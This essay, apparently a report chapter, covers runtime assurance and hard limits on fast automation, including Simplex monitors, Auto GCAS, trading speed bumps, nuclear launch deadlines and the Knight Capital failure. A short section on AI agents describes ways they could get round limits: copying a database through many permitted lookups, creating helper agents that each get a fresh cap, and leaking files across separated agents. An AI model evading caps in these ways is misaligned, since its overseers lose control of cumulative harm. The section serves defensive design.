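Caps work well when harm builds up one action at a time. When a car is heading for a wall, safety depends on whether it can still stop, much more than on how many commands it has received. Engineers handle such tasks with runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simpler one before the system becomes unsafe.

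The classic version is the Simplex architecture, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A main controller does the work. It may be a person, a neural network or anything else that is hard to verify. A backup controller can carry out a safe response, such as full braking. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch selects which controller's command takes effect.

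The design depends on telling apart states that are safe now from states that can stay safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there indefinitely. A car that hasn't hit the wall is in an admissible state. It is in a recoverable state only if its distance from the wall, *d*, is at least its stopping distance:

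*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed and *a* its braking deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. At 20 m from the wall it is still undamaged, but a collision is inevitable, so a monitor that waited for a safety rule to break would act too late.

The switching rule looks one step ahead:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
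3. If the backup could still recover from the predicted state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while the present state is still recoverable.

Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s, in which time the car travels 2 m. When the car is 28 m from the wall, holding its speed would bring it to 26 m by the next check, so the monitor allows it. At 26 m, holding its speed would bring it to 24 m, too close to stop, so the backup brakes and the car stops with 1 m to spare.

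This rule keeps the car safe however bad the main controller is. If the car starts in a recoverable state, each step either leads to another recoverable state or triggers a backup that keeps the car in one. Developers can therefore replace the main controller without reverifying the whole system's safety, which makes the method attractive when that controller is a neural network. A sophisticated controller can choose freely among commands while a simple monitor enforces the envelope.

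The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If ice limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, and a monitor that assumes a dry road will switch far too late. Engineers can add a margin, but the monitor will then interrupt the main controller more often. The monitor and the backup can also fail, as CrowdStrike's faulty validator did. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

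Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. In this design, the backup computes a complete escape plan, and the monitor accepts it only if the whole plan is safe. If the backup later fails to find a new plan, the system follows the last safe one. In their case study, this method prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands.

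The plan also has to end somewhere safe. A car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might circle in clear air. The designers must then decide when to return control to the main controller. If this happens the moment danger passes, control may switch rapidly back and forth and wear out the machinery. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a clear path or a person's decision. Another method avoids abrupt switching by choosing the safe command closest to the main controller's command, but it needs more computing power.

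### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance to stop fighter pilots from flying into the ground. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the main controller and the backup performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at five times the force of gravity.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor watching from another aircraft saw the danger in time but could only call over the radio for the student to recover, and did so three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

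*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how an automatic system keeps aircraft from crashing into the ground. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it performs an avoidance manoeuvre at the last moment and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A business case that the US Defense Department prepared in 2005–06 found that numerous warning systems had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground. Pilots turned the warnings off because too many were false, and a warning cannot help a pilot who is unconscious.

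The designers therefore worried most about false activation. They ranked their requirements in an unusual order, with doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

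To find out when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance, test pilots in the mid-1990s flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the limit was set at 1.5 s before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that late doesn't get in the way. The 1.5 s is also the entire allowance for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. If those errors add up to more than that, the system must either interrupt alert pilots or risk hitting the ground.

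The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a good safety record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their totals probably differ because they stopped counting at different times. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of ground collision the system is designed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that it can prevent 98% of those deaths is less well supported, because Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents.

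Neither the laboratory nor Lockheed Martin reports how many nuisance activations occurred, so their figures on saves can't show how often the system intervenes wrongly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights, but that is 11 an hour, so the crews were obviously provoking them. The indirect evidence is encouraging. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the pilots' main reason for trusting the system was its ability to avoid false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues cite another pilot who thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The system's continued use for more than a decade therefore suggests that false recoveries are rare, but it doesn't show how many have occurred.

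### When a limit blocks the right response

Any limit strict enough to stop malfunctioning automation will sometimes stop automation that is working correctly. If a fast-spreading attack reaches 500 laptops and the software is allowed to disconnect only 100, the attack continues on the other 400 until an analyst responds. Auto GCAS has the same weakness, because it does not recover an aircraft that is flying too slowly, even if the pilot has passed out.

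A limit is worth having if it prevents more damage from faults than it allows by blocking correct responses. Suppose a company with 10,000 laptops thinks there is a 2% chance each year that its software will wrongly disconnect them all, at a cost of $200 each. Capping disconnections at 100 would cut that loss from $2 million to $20,000, saving about $40,000 a year on average. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack in which the cap allows an extra $3 million of damage. That would cost an average of $30,000 a year, so the cap is barely worth having. If the chance of such an attack were 2%, the cap would do more harm than good.

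Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, which weakens any claim that a particular cap is right. Averages also leave out the value of surviving, so a company that the larger loss would destroy may sensibly choose a limit that costs more on average, much as people buy insurance.

Better design can reduce the conflict. The company could let the software disconnect another 100 laptops whenever an independent check confirms that the attack is spreading, up to a higher, absolute cap. In physical systems, the problem is often that the monitor switches to the backup too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that simple switching checks need little computing power but become overcautious when they rely on a conservative estimate of the states from which the system can recover. Simulating the escape manoeuvre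 as the system runs, as Auto GCAS does, usually allows more freedom, but it takes more computing power and the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A hard limit doesn't require a rule for every emergency, which advocates of autonomous agents doubt anyone can write. The $1 million cap holds whether the program buys shares because of a software bug, a stolen password or a misread instruction. Likewise, the Simplex monitor can intervene regardless of why the driver is heading for the wall.

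Designers must still foresee the kinds of harm, though. A spending cap won't prevent a leak of customer data, and Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, for which the Air Force and Lockheed Martin developed a separate system. Combining protections creates new problems. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to build.

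Auto GCAS is also an unusually favourable case, because the laws of flight are well known, the terrain hardly changes, and one manoeuvre works almost every time. It still took about 30 years to develop. A company network has no equivalent of the stopping-distance formula, and an attacker will look for states the designers left out. Limits on quantity, scope and expiry are still practical there, but they only bound the damage and don't prove that the system is safe.

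When none of the permitted actions can stop a threat, the machine can only take the partial measures it is allowed, such as disconnecting the affected computers, and call a person. The owner can permit more actions afterwards, which helps with the next attack of that kind. Whether the first loss is acceptable depends on how bad it could be. If the loss could destroy the organisation, it may be better to redesign the system so that it doesn't depend on a perfect response within seconds.

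### Harm from many permitted actions

A machine can also do serious harm without breaking any individual rule. An agent allowed to look up one customer at a time can copy the whole database by making enough requests. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on controlling AI agents and identified limiting such combined effects as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

When the actions are all of the same kind, the answer is a cumulative cap. A limit of 200 customer records a day would stop the copying early if all agents shared it. Otherwise, an agent could create helpers, each with a new limit of 200. The count therefore has to include every agent whose authority traces back to the same person or organisation, which is harder when agents pass work to other agents across several companies.

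Mixed actions are more difficult because no single count measures the harm. An agent's normal work may include reading a confidential file and emailing a supplier, but sending the email after reading the file could leak it. To catch this, the monitor has to track where information came from and where it is going, so Surapani and colleagues want a record of the data's path alongside the record of who delegated what.

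Limiting what each agent can do is a cruder solution, but it is available now. An organisation can bar any agent that reads confidential files from sending anything outside, and have a different agent that never sees the files handle the emails. The separation works only if the two agents cannot pass messages to each other, and it removes much of the convenience of a general-purpose agent. That loss is often worth accepting for a task that has to run faster than anyone can watch, because a person who finds a leak in the log afterwards can't get the file back.

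## The case for slowing the task down

A bank can hold every large payment to a new recipient for a day, which gives a clerk time to phone the customer and ask whether they made it. Without the hold, a thief with a stolen password can empty an account in seconds, and only software could react in time. The hold raises the deadline ratio from far below 1 to well above it, so the bank doesn't have to leave the decision to software.

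People who favour slowing the task down argue that many short deadlines are choices that could be changed. If they are right, lengthening those deadlines may remove the need to choose between an autonomous agent and a preset rule. There are far fewer ways to slow a task down when physics sets its deadline.

### Physical and chosen deadlines

Most deadlines have a part that nature fixes and a part that people could change.

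| Task | What physics fixes | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | How fast the current heats the line | The line's capacity |
| Pedestrian in front of a car | The stopping distance at a given speed | The speed limit |
| Electronic trade | The travel time of signals | The rule that the earlier of two equal orders trades first |
| Nuclear launch | The flight time of an incoming missile | The aim of firing before it lands |
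| Network intrusion | Very little | How much one stolen password can reach |

The deadline for responding to a short circuit comes almost entirely from physics, since even a much heavier line would overheat before anyone could diagnose the fault. A company's value doesn't depend on which of two orders arrives a microsecond earlier, so the deadline for a trade is almost entirely a matter of convention.

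Braking falls in between. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car that can brake at 8 m/s². The earlier braking formula gives a deadline of about 0.7 s at 48 km/h and 1.9 s at 30 km/h. For a surprised driver who needs 1.5 s to react, the ratio of deadline to reaction time rises from about 0.4 to 1.25, so the lower speed limit lets an ordinary driver stop in time. It also lengthens a 10 km journey from 12.5 to 20 minutes.

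### Safe default states

One way to gain time is to put the system in a state where it can wait, as nuclear reactors do by shutting down. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, the control rods that stop the chain reaction insert fully within a few seconds, whether the protection system or an operator triggers the shutdown. The protection system has several sensors and trip channels, so one broken sensor doesn't shut down the plant unnecessarily.

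Regulators then decide how long the plant must stay safe without human action. Under the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance, *Early initiation of safety systems*, safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators. An operator who needs ten minutes to diagnose the problem therefore has a deadline ratio of 3. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a standard that is now inactive, set minimum times for operators' safety actions after an automatic shutdown. Both approaches start with the time an operator should have and require engineers to provide it, rather than starting with how quickly an operator could be trained to respond.

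Older plants didn't always leave operators that much time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17*, which records an issue the agency identified in 1978, describes plants that relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. After a pipe break, operators at some of these plants had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting water to recirculating it, and a larger break could leave them less time to do so.

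A default state such as shutdown is also safe only while the equipment that maintains it keeps working. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power, and the core can melt if cooling stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted.

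A safe default still requires fast automation, because a machine has to reach the waiting state within seconds. It can do this wrongly, but it has only one simple thing to do, and people can make the harder decisions afterwards.

### Delay for everyone

When a deadline comes from competition, slowing everyone down can remove the reason to hurry. Some stock exchanges use a speed bump, a short deliberate delay on incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre.

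IEX's delay works because the exchange can update the prices of certain resting orders without being delayed itself. Fast traders then have less chance to trade against those orders at an outdated price. Delaying every message equally wouldn't end a race, because the fastest trader would still arrive first.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose a more thorough remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They blame the race on continuous trading, in which an exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive. They compared an index future traded in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price jumped, the other took a moment to follow, and a fast trader could profit from the gap. Firms spent heavily on speed, and the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed.

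Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then finds the single price at which supply meets demand. Suppose someone is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news raises their value to $100.50. In continuous trading, the seller races to withdraw the offer while several buyers race to accept it, and the seller loses $490 if a buyer is faster. In a batch auction, the seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw. If the offer stays in, buyers who have seen the news must outbid one another, which pushes the price the seller receives towards $100.50.

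Being slightly faster still helps if news arrives so late in the batch interval that only the faster trader can submit an order in time. For a speed advantage *δ* and a batch interval *τ*, this happens in a fraction *δ*/*τ* of cases. With an advantage of 100 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, speed matters in one case out of a thousand.

A tenth of a second is still shorter than human reaction time, so machines would still do the trading in a batch market. Budish and his co-authors argue that firms would have less reason to sacrifice error-checking for speed, although they accept that no market design can prevent every programming error. A check that takes a millisecond would rarely make a firm miss a trade, so firms would lose less by enforcing hard limits. Trading halts, by contrast, can stop a market for minutes, which gives people time to respond.

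### Refusing to automate

A third option is to leave the decision to people and accept that it will sometimes come too late. This makes sense when acting wrongly would be far worse than acting late. Under the earlier comparison of losses, if a false activation does 100 times as much harm as a late response, acting immediately is worthwhile only when the alarm is more than 99% likely to be real.

The Soviet Union faced this choice over nuclear retaliation. In the 1980s, officials discussed running the retaliation system in a mode, often known as the Dead Hand, in which a reserve command post would order a launch automatically after confirming nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this mode. Someone in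 the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

Refusing to automate a military response can mean giving up a deterrent. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) describes a scenario by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which autonomous US ships in the Cuban missile crisis fire on any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. If Moscow believed the ships would fire automatically, it would know that crossing the line meant war. But Moscow might think Washington was bluffing, and a technical fault could make the ships fire by accident.

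### Strategy at human pace

Refusal seems to have fewer drawbacks if people can keep the important decisions without slowing down the urgent ones. Drexler argues that they can, because people have time to think about a strategy that takes years to carry out, and the strategy can authorise prompt responses in advance. His example is US nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades and which allows a swift counterstrike.

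Drexler thinks better AI doesn't change this, because a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. If time were short, a leader could scan the list and make "a quick, gut choice". An approved strategy could also allow more flexibility in an extraordinary emergency. He thinks events requiring an entirely new, large-scale strategy at superhuman speed would be rare, so leaders who gave up control would gain little and take on more risk.

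Choosing from a list of responses prepared years in advance works well when the hard question is what to do, but less well when it is what is happening, because nobody can settle that ahead of time. A gut choice from a list is also close to a formality, which is the problem that makes fast human approval nearly worthless. Drexler's nuclear example is a good test of both weaknesses.

### Nuclear launch decisions

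The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States at around 30 minutes, or about half that for one launched at sea closer to the US coast. Detecting the attack and passing orders would take much of this time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Land-based missiles could fire about two minutes after the order, and nobody could reverse the launch.

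Physics sets the missiles' flight time, but the ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. Some US forces, particularly submarines, might survive an attack, so the president could decide later. Launching early is therefore partly a policy choice, which officials made knowing that warning systems fail.

The best-known failure happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning satellite reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflecting off high clouds over a Montana missile field looked to the satellite like the glow of rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the alarm was real. His crew found no malfunction, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch. Petrov reported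 a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles and he knew that the new system was unreliable.

The satellite warning Petrov received mistook reflected sunlight for missiles, so a better war plan wouldn't have helped him. If the plan had called for an automatic launch on a satellite warning, the false alarm would have led to war, even if planners had spent years thinking carefully about targets. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, which gave it an independent check on such reflections.

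Podvig, a co-author of that article, now considers the danger of the incident "somewhat exaggerated". The initial alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, and he thinks officers there would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov. At most, they and the political leaders might have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but didn't order a launch. The command centre would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

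The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough weapons to survive. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were expected to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. This supports a modified version of Drexler's argument. Planners can authorise fast preparation in advance and still require strong evidence before anything irreversible happens.

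Other false alarms fit this account. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran training data without telling his superiors, and every higher command centre received an alarm of a missile attack from China. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody activated the launch procedure. Podvig warns that the record is incomplete and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep opponents uncertain.

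*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), written for Congress, examines ways to relieve the time pressure on a US president. It recommends better warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications that can survive an attack. It recommends keeping the option of prompt launch, because the option helps to deter an attack and because waiting could leave the country worse off in an extreme case. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the present policy also point out that US forces can withstand a first strike and that no rule requires the president to launch on warning. These points partly undermine the defenders' case, because the option to launch quickly is less valuable if the president can safely wait.

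### Objections and replies

The main objection to slowing the task down is that one side often cannot do it alone. Suppose two trading firms split a $10 million prize equally if they are equally fast, but otherwise the faster one takes it all. Extra speed costs $3 million. If neither firm buys it, each makes $5 million. If one does, it makes $7 million and the other gets nothing. If both do, each makes $2 million. Each firm does better by buying speed whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither bought it.

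A rule that binds both firms solves this problem. An exchange can therefore introduce batches even when a single trader would gain nothing by waiting. Traders may move to a faster exchange, though, so a regulator might have to impose the delay on the whole market. Rivals without a common regulator need an agreement and a way to check that each side is keeping it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites in 1987. The paper describes the same problem among AI companies, whose leaders said in September 2026 that none of them could slow down alone.

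Autonomy would be harder to inspect than missiles, since a software update could remove the human approval step after the inspectors had left. Criminals won't agree to slow down. A company can still give itself more time to respond by limiting what one stolen password can reach, but an intruder who is already copying files will keep copying them while staff meet to decide what to do.

Delay also harms people. A bank's hold may stop a customer from paying an urgent medical bill, and a reactor that shuts down unnecessarily leaves the grid short of power. Budish and his co-authors can easily answer this objection for markets, because few ordinary investors would notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Elsewhere, designers can exempt urgent cases, but a thief can imitate any case they exempt. A fair comparison weighs the harm a delay causes on all the ordinary days against the harm it prevents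 on the rare bad one.

Some systems can't pause safely. An aeroplane has to stay in the air, and a ship under missile attack can't postpone the impact. Supporters of slowing down can reply that people should avoid building systems that depend on an instant response, but that is little help to the crew of a ship already at sea. For these tasks, a machine has to act first, and slowing down can at most give people more time for the decisions that follow.

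### Errors and who answers for them

Slowing a task down gives people time to gather evidence, which reduces false activations but leads to more late or missed responses. It doesn't guarantee good judgement. Petrov reasoned soundly that the alarm was false because a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but an attacker who knew his rule could have launched only five at first. Waiting for confirmation protects against a mistaken launch without relying on an officer to guess correctly.

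Slowing the task down also leaves a person who can answer for the decision, provided that person really had a choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires information, authority, independence and time. The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, so it is clear who would be responsible, but ten minutes may not be enough for an informed decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it, which is close to publishing a deadline ratio.

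They would also have decision-makers record the evidence and any challenge before acting, and have later reviewers judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Petrov had no such protection. Investigators examined his conduct afterwards, and he believed they wanted to blame him for flaws in a system the military had rushed into service. At Toyota, by contrast, any worker on the production line may pull a cord to halt it, and nobody may punish them for it.

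Whoever imposes a delay is also responsible for the harm it causes. That harm is easy to overlook, because a bank can count the frauds it stopped but may never hear about the customer who missed a deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a regulator could look successful by counting only the accidents that a delay prevented.

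## Do limits contain fast errors? Financial markets

Stock markets provide some of the best evidence on hard limits because exchanges keep precise records and regulators publish long investigations of serious failures. There is strong evidence that a limit can protect the firm that sets it. It is less clear that limits on each firm protect the whole market, because a firm often protects itself by selling, or refusing to buy, just when everyone else is doing the same.

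### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight used a router, a program called SMARS, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To take part in a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.

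The eighth server still held code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders for the new scheme started the old function on that server. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. This routine change disabled the function's limit, which was part of the same software it was limiting.

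Without a working counter, the server kept trading for customers who already had their shares. It turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

People had time to prevent this. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails about an error it labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so the warning went unused even though the deadline ratio was probably well above 1 at that point.

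Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account. Their main risk monitor, PMON, showed only completed trades and couldn't stop new ones. It raised no automatic alarm and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from.

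The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused incoming orders to start Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff needed a correct diagnosis within minutes to repair the router, but they could have disconnected it without one.

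### Which limit would have stopped it

Knight was already under a legal duty to have limits that could block such orders. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and began to apply the following July. Before an order leaves the firm, a broker's automated controls must be reasonably designed to block it if

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, or
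- it looks like a mistake, because its price or size is out of range or it duplicates another order.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer with a fast trading program can't loosen them. SEC staff guidance says the people who watch for problems must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule lets the broker set each threshold.

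If Knight's router built up its $6.65 billion of unwanted positions evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second.

| Limit | What Knight had | When it would have stopped the router |
|---|---|---|
| Shares traded may not exceed shares ordered | No such check on the router's output | At the first excess order |
| $2 million in the internal account | The limit, but with no link to the router | After about 1 second |
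| Total for the firm, say $100 million | No automatic block | After about 40 seconds |
| Price within 9.5% of the market | The limit, but it didn't cover these orders | Never |
| Staff disconnect the router | No procedure | After about 45 minutes, the time Knight took to stop the orders |

Comparing shares traded with shares ordered is the best of these checks. It would trigger first, and it would rarely block proper trades, because filling a customer's order should never take more shares than the customer asked for. The $2 million limit is harder to judge, because the account also held positions from ordinary business and a strict block might have stopped proper trades. Even the $100 million cap would have reduced the loss to about $7 million, assuming Knight's loss was proportional to the size of its positions. The price limit shows that not every limit contains this kind of error, since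 millions of unwanted trades can ruin a firm even when each is at a reasonable price.

With no cap on its exposure, Knight lost about $10 million for every minute its staff took to stop the router. Others were affected too, since in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. According to the order, Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight changed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

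Knight's failure shows what can happen without working limits, but it doesn't quite prove that limits work. A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 is stronger evidence. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program that sold it in small pieces over the day, and the trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales. The blocks were far too loose, since they let through more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The slow rate of selling contained the error by giving the trader time to cancel more than 99% of the $189 billion. European share prices still fell sharply for a few minutes.

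### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of a whole market happened on 6 May 2010, two years before Knight's. That afternoon, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), whose final findings are dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

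The official account starts with an investment firm that set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader could have arranged a single block sale or managed the selling personally, but chose a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

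The 9% rate limit allowed faster selling as the market became more disturbed. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. Each trade counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the same contracts then circulated until volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new investors had arrived. A fixed cap on contracts per minute would have avoided this feedback.

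There weren't enough buyers who wanted to hold the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 E-mini contracts, net of purchases, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. The original program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales.

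At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard checks whether pending stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would push the price outside a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

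CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. The exchange was judging its own safeguard, but an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Drum (2010), writing in Mother Jones, found it unsettling that such a short pause could apparently steady the market. Five seconds is long enough for a person to press a button but hardly long enough to find out why prices are collapsing, so programs probably supplied much of the early response. Because the safeguard acts when prices are falling fastest, some rebound might have followed without it.

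The official explanation of the fall is disputed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) recounts the objections of Nanex, a market-data company. Nanex found that the selling program mostly waited for buyers to come to it and made most of its sales after the market had hit bottom. The official figures are consistent with that timing, since the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves about 40,000 sold during the recovery. Large automatic sales evidently didn't have to push prices down when buyers were present. In 2015 US prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

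### When every firm protects itself

The five-second pause ended the fall in the futures, but a second crisis was starting in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs were set to stop automatically after an unusually large price move, so that staff could check for bad data and decide how much more risk to take. Each limit was sensible, but together they removed many buyers from the market.

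Some shares in large companies then traded for a cent. Firms that had to quote a price at all times often did so with a stub quote, an offer so far from the market price that they never expected anyone to accept it. When the real offers disappeared, automatic sell orders reached the stub quotes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

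Stopping trading is a safe default for a firm only if it can wait to adjust its own position, and even then it may not be safe for others. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 10,000 shares near the current price, and each will withdraw if the price falls 5%. Before the fall, they can easily absorb a sale of 60,000 shares. If a fall triggers all ten limits, there are no buyers for the same sale. Tighter limits would protect each firm better, but the buyers would withdraw sooner.

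Knight should still have stopped trading, because its router was sending unwanted orders and stopping it would have helped everyone. The trouble in 2010 came from firms that stopped providing liquidity others relied on. Rules that limit individual firms therefore need to cover what happens when many firms reach their limits together.

### Crashes lasting less than a second

Smaller crashes happen far more often, and most end before anyone could respond. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices. In each case, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* gives the period as January 2006 to February 2011, which works out at about 14 cases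 per trading day across the market.

The researchers argued that these events mark a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Longer events followed a power law, in which small moves greatly outnumber large ones. The power law stopped fitting when they included crashes shorter than about 0.65 s or spikes shorter than about 0.95 s. They compared the 0.65 s threshold with the time a chess grandmaster takes to see that her king is in checkmate.

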